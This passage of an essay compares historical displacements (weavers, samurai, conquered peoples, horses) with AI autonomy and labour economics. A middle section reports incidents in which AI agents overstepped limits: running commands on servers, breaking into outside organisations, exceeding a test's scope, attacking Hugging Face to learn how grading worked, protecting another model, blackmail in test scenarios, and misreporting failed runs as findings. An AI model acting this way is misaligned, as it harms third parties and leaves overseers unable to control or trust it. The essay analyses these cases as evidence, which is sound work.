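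The winners of the Spanish conquest of Mexico were human, and they shared very little of what they gained. Estimates of Mexico's population before the conquest vary enormously, but most imply that the large majority of its people died within a century, chiefly in epidemics. The Spanish crown and settlers took land and tribute. Some of Spain's allies did better than others. Tlaxcala, for example, kept some self-government under Spanish rule.

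Spaniards needed the survivors' work, but being needed gave the survivors little protection, as on the American cotton plantations. From the 1570s, communities across the highlands of Peru had to send about a seventh of their adult men each year to mine silver at Potosí. Where local workers died or escaped, colonists in the Americas bought enslaved Africans.

In Australia, British settlers mostly wanted land, though cattle stations in the north came to rely on Aboriginal stockmen and often paid them in rations. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that colonists who want territory rather than labour have reason to remove the people already living there. Settlers drove Aboriginal people off pasture and killed many who resisted, while disease killed many more. Governments later confined survivors to missions and reserves. Australia's highest court did not recognise Aboriginal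 title to land until 1992, more than two centuries after the first settlement.

The dispossession of Aboriginal Australians is the most troubling of these cases for the debate about AI, because it shows what can happen when the winners want what the losers own and have little use for their work. It also shows that people can lose without being obsolete in any general sense. Aboriginal Australians knew how to live well in places where settlers starved, but this knowledge did not protect them because the settlers were converting the land to sheep pasture.

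The losses in these cases were also connected across borders, so a displacement can look fairly gentle in an account limited to one country. The weavers whom Parliament hoped to send to North America would have settled on land that had belonged to other people. Much of the grain that undercut British landlords also grew on such land. The British cotton boom relied on an American crop that grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, largely through the work of enslaved people on land taken from Native Americans. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who describe that growth as a responsive supply of raw material and leave out slavery.

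| | Weavers | Landowners | Samurai | Conquered peoples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost | About 240,000 hand weavers at the peak | Britain's landed families | Roughly one in twenty Japanese people | Millions of people in the Americas, Australia and elsewhere |
| Who gained | Mill owners and buyers of cloth | Industrialists, then voters and buyers of bread | The new state and the samurai who ran it | Empires, settlers and some local allies |
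| What still needed people | Minding looms and guarding mills | Nearly all work, including farming | The army, offices and schools | Mines and farms, though some settlers mainly wanted land |
| Where the losers went | Most stayed on at falling pay, and some found other work | Most stayed rich but lost power | Public posts, business, farming or poverty | Many died, and others ended up in forced labour, missions or reserves |
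| How long it took | About 40 years | More than a century | About eight years | From a few years to more than a century |

Human winners therefore remained in all four cases, as the argument requires. But those winners, like the mamluks, still needed other people, so we can't tell from the record whether human winners would remain without that need.

Past displacements produced winners fairly consistently, but the treatment of the losers varied much more. The aristocracy kept its money partly because it had helped to write the laws, and many samurai had friends in the government that abolished their privileges. Weavers had no vote and no legal right to bargain collectively. Conquered peoples usually had no standing in the institutions that decided what would happen to them. Political power before the displacement seems to have mattered at least as much as usefulness afterwards, so people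 who wait until AI has taken the jobs before asking for a share of the gains may have less power to secure one.

### What the record cannot show

These four cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample of past displacements. We remember weavers and samurai partly because they resisted. Telephone operators lost their work to machines without any equivalent of the Luddites, and few people tell their story as a tragedy. A list of remembered cases probably makes the typical displacement look more violent than it was.

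But people can also forget large losses. According to Allen's 2017 paper, most women in Britain spun wool at home by 1770. When machines took over spinning, families in farming villages lost the women's earnings and had to live on a labourer's wage. Allen calls this the first large-scale technological unemployment. The Hammonds thought that displaced spinners had quickly found other work, and many in Lancashire did, but Gloucestershire women who lost their spinning income couldn't simply become Lancashire weavers. The displaced spinners may have outnumbered the hand-loom weavers many times over, yet hardly anyone cites them in debates about AI.

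Writers on conquest, like people who cite the mamluk coup, select cases in which the takeover succeeded. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs each danger from AI with cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm, so it leaves out failed invasions. In 1896, for example, an Ethiopian army defeated Italy at Adwa and kept the country independent.

A different distortion affects the claim that some humans always win. Imagine many worlds in which people develop powerful technologies. In some worlds the technologies are safe, and in others they usually kill everyone. Historians in both kinds of world see an unbroken record of human survival, because the worlds where everyone died have no historians. That record therefore gives a historian little help in telling which kind of world they live in.

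This selection effect is strongest for extinction, because people who had only lost their influence could still write about it, as many conquered peoples have. But there is some selection for loss of control too, since anyone still able to decide what to do about AI belongs to a species that has not yet lost control.

These cases provide little evidence about whether all humans could lose to a technology, because the technologies involved, such as the power loom and the rifle, were never going to displace everyone.

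Laplace's rule of succession shows how much an estimate from past cases depends on which cases count as tests. After *n* trials without a failure, the rule puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(*n* + 2). If the four cases were genuine tests of whether humans could all lose, the chance of that happening next time would be one in six. With a hundred such tests, it would be below 1%. But if none of the four could have ended that way, *n* is zero and the rule gives one half, which reflects a lack of evidence and is not a forecast. The same caution applies to alarming precedents such as the aristocracy. A forecast has to rest mostly on evidence about AI itself.

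The record is still good evidence about how groups of people treat one another when one of them gains a new advantage, and AI may well remain a tool that such groups use. Displacement by machines that need no human partner is different, and the nearest precedents may be animals such as horses, which left no account of being displaced.

Saying that "humans won" groups the people who gained with those who lost. Weavers did not share in a mill owner's gains just because they were both human, and an Aboriginal family driven from a river in 1840 gained nothing from the growth of the wool trade. Whether a displacement had human winners depends on who counts as "us", and the people who write the history are usually descended from those who did well.

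In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration reported that the weavers accepted the case for protecting new inventions more readily than the committee had expected of people in their position. The same report described the weavers' districts as close to famine.

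## How far AI systems act on their own

The power loom and the rifle needed people to work them, so their history cannot tell us how much an AI system will do alone. That takes evidence about the systems themselves. It helps to divide autonomy into four abilities:

- *Carrying out steps*: a person sets the task and the method, and the system does the work unaided.
- *Choosing subgoals*: a person sets the goal, and the system decides how to reach it.
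- *Pursuing its own ends*: the system works towards something that nobody gave it to do.
- *Keeping the proceeds*: the system holds on to what it earns and reinvests it for itself.

An honest mill manager carries out steps and chooses subgoals on the owner's behalf. An embezzler does all four.

### Matters of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Together the grades make up an "agentic profile". A chatbot that answers questions about law, medicine and cookery, for example, is very general but affects very little until somebody acts on its advice. A driverless taxi has nearly the opposite profile, because it does one narrow job but affects its surroundings directly.

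Of the four dimensions, goal complexity comes closest to measuring the ability to choose subgoals. None of them measures whose goal the agent is pursuing or who keeps the money it makes, so a profile can help show whether an AI could replace a mill's workers and managers, but not whether it would replace the owner.

### Carrying out steps

In May 2026 AI agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He wanted to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days, at a list price of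 about $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, although anyone can inspect the code.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner set Claude to work on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

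The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute and recorded 695 changes in one hour on 6 May. Nobody could approve changes at that rate, so Sumner supervised the process and left the reviewers to check most of the code. About two minutes into the main run, the agents began to interfere with one another's files, and Sumner had Claude ban the commands responsible. Later, some agents wrote suspiciously long comments to justify poor workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

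The agents also had an unusually good way to check their work. Bun's existing tests contain more than a million checks, and they work whichever language Bun is written in. Sumner adopted the new version only after it had passed all of them on six kinds of computer. Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described the project as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and Sumner did much of that engineering. Sumner also made the two most important decisions, which were whether to translate everything at once and how closely to follow the old design. The rewrite is therefore strong evidence that agents can take thousands of steps without a person approving each one, but much weaker evidence that they can set a project's direction.

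### Choosing subgoals

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes giving a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, far looser instructions. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, proposed prices and wrote a marketing plan. It then began scheduling its own future tasks and asked whether it could start sending public records requests.

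At that point Mollick told Fable to make a demonstration instead, partly because he worried that the business would charge people for something poor. He would have been impressed by the plan if his MBA students had written it. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick doubts that AI can yet run a business consistently on its own, but suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt.

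Mollick had asked only for money, so Fable chose the customers, product and prices itself. It was worse at noticing its bad choices. Mollick also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard 1941 literature course in a fun and engaging way. Fable built an accurate but joyless website for a 15-week course, with tests, and when Mollick complained, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

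The research group Epoch AI has found similar weaknesses by testing AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. Epoch grades each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

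The models did better when the task was clearly defined. In one open-ended test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. In the November tests, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for autonomy because a system that can't recognise better work is likely to misjudge when its own is finished.

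Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. But the test may also make AI look less useful than it is, because dropping tasks that AI has mastered leaves only those it can't quite do. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

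The figure is lower for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released.

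A pre-release version of Fable 5 also did much of the work on Bun, so the kind of work probably explains much of the difference. The agents on Bun could run a million checks at any time, while an architect's client has no such test for whether a drawing is good.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this difference. They argue that as agents become cheaper and more capable, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check what agents have done. Suppose an agent drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer charges $200 to check it. Halving the agent's price saves $1, while skipping the lawyer saves $200. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to skip such checks. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may have the same blind spots. Sumner used Claude to check Claude, but the existing tests provided a separate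 check.

If they are right, companies may give agents more autonomy before the agents can use it well. The number of decisions people hand over is therefore a poor measure of how well AI makes them.

### Pursuing ends that nobody set

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly acted in ways their developers had not wanted, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than others it had already reported.

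Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins by Claude at outside organisations. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Claude therefore had some reason to treat real computers as part of an exercise.

That excuse applies less well to another case, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

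It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, so four in 481 million understates the chance that a model will misbehave when it can. Claude also did that closer look, so the search relied on AI to check AI. The institute's figure of nine in 43 overstates the chance, because it comes from a hacking test with the usual safeguards off.

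A model that breaks a rule does not necessarily have a goal of its own. It may break the rule to complete the task it was given, as seems to have happened in most of these incidents. The workarounds that Anthropic describes helped Claude get information it was looking for, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading the task it had set them.

Anthropic explains its own incidents in much the same way. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already written in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

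The company has a reason to prefer this explanation, because overeagerness sounds easier to correct than ambition. Outsiders can look for behaviour that overeagerness would not explain, such as a model sacrificing its assigned task for something else or working towards the same goal in many unrelated tasks.

Anthropic has published some evidence of AI systems acting on their own. Case studies on its research blog describe models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. In its earlier research, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Protecting another model is hard to explain as an overeager attempt to complete the assigned task. But researchers design such scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can do, not how often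 it would do it in a workplace. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. And a model that protects another in one scenario may be imitating the loyalty it found in human writing rather than following a plan that it carries from one task to the next.

Whether an agent has a bad goal or only pursues its goal in a bad way matters less when the task has no end. An agent that breaks rules to fetch a document has no further reason to break them once it has the document, but an agent with what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, such as making as much money as possible, never finishes. Dung's argument that AI will seek power applies to that goal even if a person chose it. Many companies already give their managers roughly this instruction, and rely on law, conscience and fatigue to limit how far the managers go in following it.

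### Keeping the proceeds

Mollick's business never opened, but any profit would have gone to him. In 2025 Anthropic had an earlier version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude sold some goods for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and lost money. The companies that had set up the experiment bore the loss.

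Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. After it promoted a new cryptocurrency, admirers sent it coins worth far more. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

In these cases, an AI could influence how much money came in, but people owned the money and could stop the AI from spending it. AI systems can't legally own property, but an agent that had the only password to an account could still spend the money in it.

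Cost might not stop an AI from supporting itself. By Sumner's figures, the rewrite of Bun cost about $230 a day for each of the 64 copies of Claude, or somewhat more if fewer ran for part of the time. Many skilled workers earn more than that. An agent that did skilled work as reliably as they do could pay for its own computing and still have money to run more copies. Judging by Epoch's results, present agents seem to fall short mainly on reliability.

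An AI can also lose its owner's money without anyone else gaining it. Catalini and colleagues describe agents that use up real resources to produce "counterfeit utility", work that scores well on whatever their employer measures but misses what the employer wanted. For example, a sales agent whose employer counts meetings might book thousands of them with people who will never buy anything. Past displacements offer few examples of this kind of loss, since the mill owners and their customers largely gained what the weavers lost.

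### Which abilities the argument needs

To replace both workers and managers, AI has to carry out steps and choose subgoals in nearly every kind of work. Current systems can carry out very long series of steps when they can reliably check the results. They can also choose plausible subgoals, but they still need people to tell them when a choice was poor.

These two abilities would be enough for most people to lose to a few, because the elite Carvalho fears would want obedient agents. Evidence that AI has no goals of its own therefore eases only the fear of a machine takeover.

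For even the owners of AI systems to lose in the way Dung describes, some systems must have goals that their owners did not choose, or pursue the chosen goals without restraint. The incidents of 2026 are a warning about the lack of restraint, but there is little sign so far of systems pursuing lasting goals from one task to the next. For AIs to own themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest they might, they must also keep what they earn, and the systems that have handled money so far did so for somebody else.

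The version in which competition leaves owners with only nominal control requires neither of these abilities, only agents whose work is too fast and complicated for their owners to follow and rivals who will overtake anyone who stops to check. The rewrite of Bun met the speed condition. It added about a million lines of code in 11 days, so Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to keep up. But no competitor forced Sumner to accept the result, and Bun could have stayed as it was if the tests had failed.

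## Whether displaced people find new work

Even if AI agents can work alone, people may still have plenty to do. Lancashire spinners who lost their work to machines could become weavers, but when the weavers lost theirs, they had no comparable work to move into. Which of these outcomes people displaced by AI face depends on how much new work appears and whether people or machines do it.

### How new tasks have offset automation

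Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales, and either people or machines can do each of these. The paper arranges the tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, with those that most favour people at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point called I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, where each task always earns the same share of income, labour's share of income is N − I.

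Suppose N = 1 and I = 0.4. Machines do the tasks from 0 to 0.4, people do those from 0.4 to 1, and labour's share is 0.6. If engineers automate more tasks, so that I = 0.5, labour's share falls to 0.5. But new tasks may also appear that only people can do, such as repairing the new machines. If these raise N to 1.1, labour's share is 1.1 − 0.5, which is 0.6 again. The line is always one unit long, so it now runs from 0.1 to 1.1, and the oldest tasks, those from 0 to 0.1, are no longer done.

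If machines take the new tasks too, then when N rises to 1.1, people are left with the tasks from 0.5 to 1, and labour's share stays at 0.5. If N kept rising, the old tasks that drop out would eventually include human ones, and the share would fall further. The model's usual assumption that people have their greatest advantage in the newest tasks rules this out. That assumption describes the past two centuries reasonably well, but a general substitute would make it false, so using the model to predict that work will always come back assumes the point in dispute.

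Workers' total pay can rise even when their share of output falls. If an economy produces 100 and labour's share is 0.6, workers earn 60. When automation cuts the share to 0.5, they earn more only if output rises above 120. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that the machines most likely to hurt workers are mediocre ones, which they call "so-so technologies". Automated customer service, for example, replaces staff without saving companies very much. A machine that greatly reduces production costs raises demand for the work people still do.

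In the United States, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped to cut labour's share of agricultural income from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. But economic activity was moving from farms to industry, which needed more labour. Labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of job.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, almost offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%, a shortfall that cut demand for labour by about 10% over the 30 years.

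Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation and new tasks from changes in each industry's labour share. They removed the part of each change that wages and the cost of capital could explain, then treated any remaining fall as automation and any remaining rise as new tasks. A fall caused by weaker trade unions would therefore look like automation. Their estimates did match other measures of automation and new work, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

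### Where new jobs came from

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate that most Americans now work in specialties that emerged after 1940. They compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles, which staff update as new titles appear on census forms. For example, the bureau added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

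Many of these specialties existed before they had their own job titles. People looked after fingernails long before 2000, for example, but the trade got its own title only once it was large enough. A few specialties were entirely new. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle", and in 1910 both gave "Inventor, aeroplane".

Autor and colleagues also compared the job titles with the text of American patents. Some patents described ways to improve what an occupation produced, such as a method of strengthening fingernails, and new job titles tended to follow. Others described machines that did the workers' own tasks, such as sorting the post, and these did not lead to new titles. New work also appeared more slowly in occupations where competition from Chinese imports reduced demand, and faster in those where changes in the age of the population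 increased it.

In the past, new work came mostly from other inventions that happened to arrive at the same time as automation, which weakens the claim that automation creates its own replacement jobs. Inventions that automate work and inventions that create it were both common for a century, but that does not guarantee that inventions that create work will keep appearing.

The kinds of new jobs have also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, many were middle-paid jobs in factories and offices. Since 1980 most have been in well-paid professions, with a smaller group in low-paid services. AI now threatens to do the most work in the professions, so they may not remain the main source of new jobs over the next four decades.

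### What happened to horses

Until about 1920, people who expected machines to make horses redundant were repeatedly wrong. England began building many canals around 1750. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a barge as in a cart, so some observers expected the country to need far fewer horses. But demand for horses held up because cheap transport encouraged people to send far more goods.

Railways, which looked like a more serious threat, created work for horses as well as taking it away. In the terms of the task model, they automated long journeys and created new short ones, which went to horses because passengers and goods still had to get to and from stations. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one was left. But the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The United States had 4.3 million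 horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to economist Brian Albrecht's essay *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026).

The internal combustion engine ended this growth because it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did, though this took decades. The first petrol tractors were enormous, and they could plough but not work among growing crops. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall, a tractor released in 1924, could drive between rows of crops, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling loads. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses. But by 1950 the American horse population was 70% below its peak, and by 1960 about 85% below. Racing and pony rides survived because the customers specifically wanted a horse.

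*Will we ever run out of new jobs?* quotes an imagined conversation in which one horse reassures another that new jobs have always turned up before. According to the same passage, people slaughtered the horses they no longer needed. But many farmers kept their old animals and did not replace them. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940.

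The number of horses fell mainly because their owners stopped breeding them, but people do not have children to suit employers. If demand for human work collapsed, poverty or dependence on other sources of income would appear long before the population shrank.

In the early 1980s, when American unemployment was above 10%, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that computers could do to workers what the tractor had done to horses. Unemployment then fell, and most economists came to regard the comparison as a mistake. Leontief was wrong about computers, but the computers of the 1980s were more like the railways than the tractor, since they took over particular tasks and left people many others.

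### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Many economists think *comparative advantage* protects human workers. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it does relatively well. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still employ the secretary, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on her clients. Machines cannot have a comparative advantage in everything, so there will always be something for people to specialise in.

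Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work. Suppose a horse can either plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons over one mile, say), and a tractor can either plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

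A farmer with one horse and one tractor has 3 acres to plough each day and rents out any spare time for haulage. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has two-fifths of the day left and can haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has three-fifths of the day left and can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles of haulage a day.

If haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile, a horse earns the farmer $2 a day, and at an upkeep of $1 it is well worth keeping. Then tractors and lorries become common, and the price of haulage falls to 5 cents. The horse now earns 50 cents a day, while cheaper feed has reduced its upkeep only to 80 cents. The farmer gets rid of it, even though it is as strong as ever and still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

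Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that some work is worth giving to a horse or a person if their upkeep is free, but not that the work will pay for their upkeep. In Hanson's forecast, the work the bookkeeper can still find pays too little to live on.

The example also limits the farmer to one tractor. Comparative advantage is most reassuring when the better worker is scarce, like a lawyer with too few hours in the day. If the farmer can easily buy another tractor, the horse is worth using only if it costs less than extra tractor time for the same work. People could end up in the horse's position because copying an AI is much quicker than raising a worker.

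Cheaper goods would help people more than cheaper hay helped horses. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needed a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time, and these probably became no cheaper. AI might cut the cost of housing and medicine as well as food. People could then live on much lower wages, though how they fared would depend on whether wages or living costs fell faster.

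### How people differ from horses

One reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that horses could not use the tractors that replaced them. When machines made food cheap, farmers could still earn a good living because each used the machines to produce far more of it, while a horse's output stayed the same. People can also learn new trades and invent better tools, so AI may make their work more valuable.

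This difference is real, but it helps workers only while a person with a machine produces enough more than the machine alone to cover the person's wage. If tools for human workers improved by 2% a year and fully automatic systems by 10%, after 20 years the tools would be about 1.5 times as good as they were and the automatic systems nearly 7 times as good. Investors would put most of their money into the automatic systems, and the person would eventually add too little to be worth paying.

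Horses also bought nothing. The savings from mechanised farming went to people, who spent them on things that horses could not supply. Albrecht builds his case on this point. He traces every dollar of spending back through its supply chain, as Leontief did. The money spent on a cup of coffee, for example, goes to a barista, a roaster, a lorry driver and a farmer. Demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money anyone spent went to a human worker anywhere in the supply chain.

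Albrecht does not think spending is heading that way. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on goods. As goods became cheaper, they spent a larger share on services such as health care, education and restaurants, and services now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Workers receive a larger share of the income from services than from goods. The industries that buy the most software also pay a larger share of their income to workers (67%) than those that buy the least (55%), although one might expect software to replace their staff first.

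He then calculates a minimum for labour's share of income if AI takes over 85% of the economy. The other 15% includes care of the elderly, surgery, skilled trades and live performance. If human labour makes up at least 30% of the value of that part, labour's share of income would be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

The calculation is right but much less comforting than Albrecht suggests. Labour now receives about 60% of income in rich countries, so if its share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to be more than 13 times as large for workers to earn as much in total as they do today. Zero is also too strict a test, since machines displaced horses without eliminating all demand for them.

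Albrecht accepts that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour and cheaper, it would replace people completely, but he doubts that AI will become a perfect substitute. His evidence from services and software is a good reason to expect plenty of work for people in the near future, but it comes from a time when machines could not teach a class or nurse a patient.

### Whether people will pay for a person

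Some jobs might remain even if machines could do them perfectly, because customers want a human to do them. People watch human chess players although computers play far better. Albrecht cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects richer people to spend more on "relational" goods, which appeal partly because of who provides them. In one experiment, learning that others could not have an artwork raised the value people placed on it by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if an AI had.

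The economist Philip Trammell doubts that people's preference for work done by humans can support wages forever. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soft-drink market. Its share fell below 20% as companies introduced diet versions, energy drinks and flavoured water, even though many people still liked the original. AI could likewise keep inventing new things to enjoy, each drawing a little spending away from human musicians and waiters. Going to a concert also takes time that people could spend on whatever AI offers.

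Albrecht replies that the new products would have to draw spending away from every human service at once. He also cites research finding that rising incomes account for more than 75% of the long shift from farming to manufacturing to services, and changes in relative prices for the rest. On this evidence, people buy more services mainly because they are richer, so AI that made everyone richer would increase demand for services.

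However, this research cannot show whether people wanted the service or the person providing it, because until recently customers could rarely buy the service without the person. Somebody who paid a travel agent in 1985 may just have wanted a flight. The experiments on art do separate the two preferences, which makes them better evidence, but their results may not apply to insurance or plumbing, which few people buy the way they buy paintings.

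Unlike horses, people also own savings, houses and shares, and can vote to receive part of what machines produce. This is a good reason to expect people to fare better than horses did, but income from property or the state would not give anyone a job.

### The cognitive ladder

Carvalho doubts that people displaced by AI can move to work that needs more thought, as workers are often said to have done when machines took over much of the work that needed strength. In McKinsey's *AI, strategy, and the future of work*, an interview, he argues that AI automates cognitive tasks, which are what humans are good at and what set us apart from everything else on the planet. He adds that the machines of the Industrial Revolution automated very specific tasks, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. If machines can do our thinking, it is hard to name a more demanding kind of work that people could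 move to.

Displaced workers have not always moved into more skilled work. The early factories replaced skilled artisans and left people with cruder work, and workers displaced by AI might also move into less skilled jobs. Carvalho describes research by Gustavo de Souza on Brazilian factories that adopted software to predict breakdowns and plan maintenance. The factories hired fewer office workers, but they hired more manual workers because the machines could run with fewer interruptions.

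Many tasks that are easy for people, such as moving around a cluttered room, are still hard for robots. Computer scientists call this *Moravec's paradox*. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to an economic model of advanced AI and finds that, if these remain costly enough to automate, labour keeps a positive share of income even with unlimited computing power. AI would then do professional work, while people did physical work such as repairs and cleaning. This outcome depends on robots staying expensive, which nobody can guarantee.

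Carvalho is less pessimistic about the near future. He says that people will be "in the loop for the foreseeable future", and that the demand AI creates by raising productivity has so far roughly offset the jobs it takes. He thinks it is too early to judge how fast new tasks will appear that people do better than AI.

### Work when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, one of the economists behind the task model, drops its assumption that new tasks go to people. He assumes that computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power (*compute*), and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

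Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, is essential to growth. *Supplementary* work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and academic economics as examples. Machines must eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because the limited number of people would otherwise hold back the whole economy. People alone may continue to do some supplementary work.

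Comparative advantage would not reserve any essential task for people. Suppose AI made all the medicines and people did all the nursing. As computers multiplied, the supply of medicines would grow while the amount of nursing stayed the same, and it would soon be worth using some of the computers to nurse.

People would still earn wages, but the cost of replacing them would limit how much. Suppose that automating an hour of a nurse's work takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit could produce £3 of value elsewhere. The nurse can then earn at most £30 an hour, and that limit stays the same even if the economy acquires a thousand times as many computers. People doing supplementary work that isn't automated would earn less than their limit, because the work would be left to them only if they did it more cheaply than machines could.

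Labour's share of income would therefore shrink towards zero even if nobody's pay fell. If all human work is worth 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, people earn half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units, people earn 1% for the same work at the same wages.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. If a group of workers moved to an island and worked as they do today, without AI, they would produce as much as they did before. If their work were worth less than that in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them, so as a group they cannot be earning less.

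Whether displaced workers fare better than horses depends on whether they could support themselves apart from the AI economy, as on Restrepo's island. His argument works only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof would fail if workers also needed scarce land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for it, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of both. Horses could not live apart from the human economy because they needed pasture, which its owners could use for something else. Duvenaud fears that people could end up in the same position, because an acre of land could one day power millions of artificial minds.

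Restrepo's result about labour's share is more secure than the one about wages. The share falls whenever wages have a ceiling and output does not. Wages keep their value only if land and energy stay affordable.

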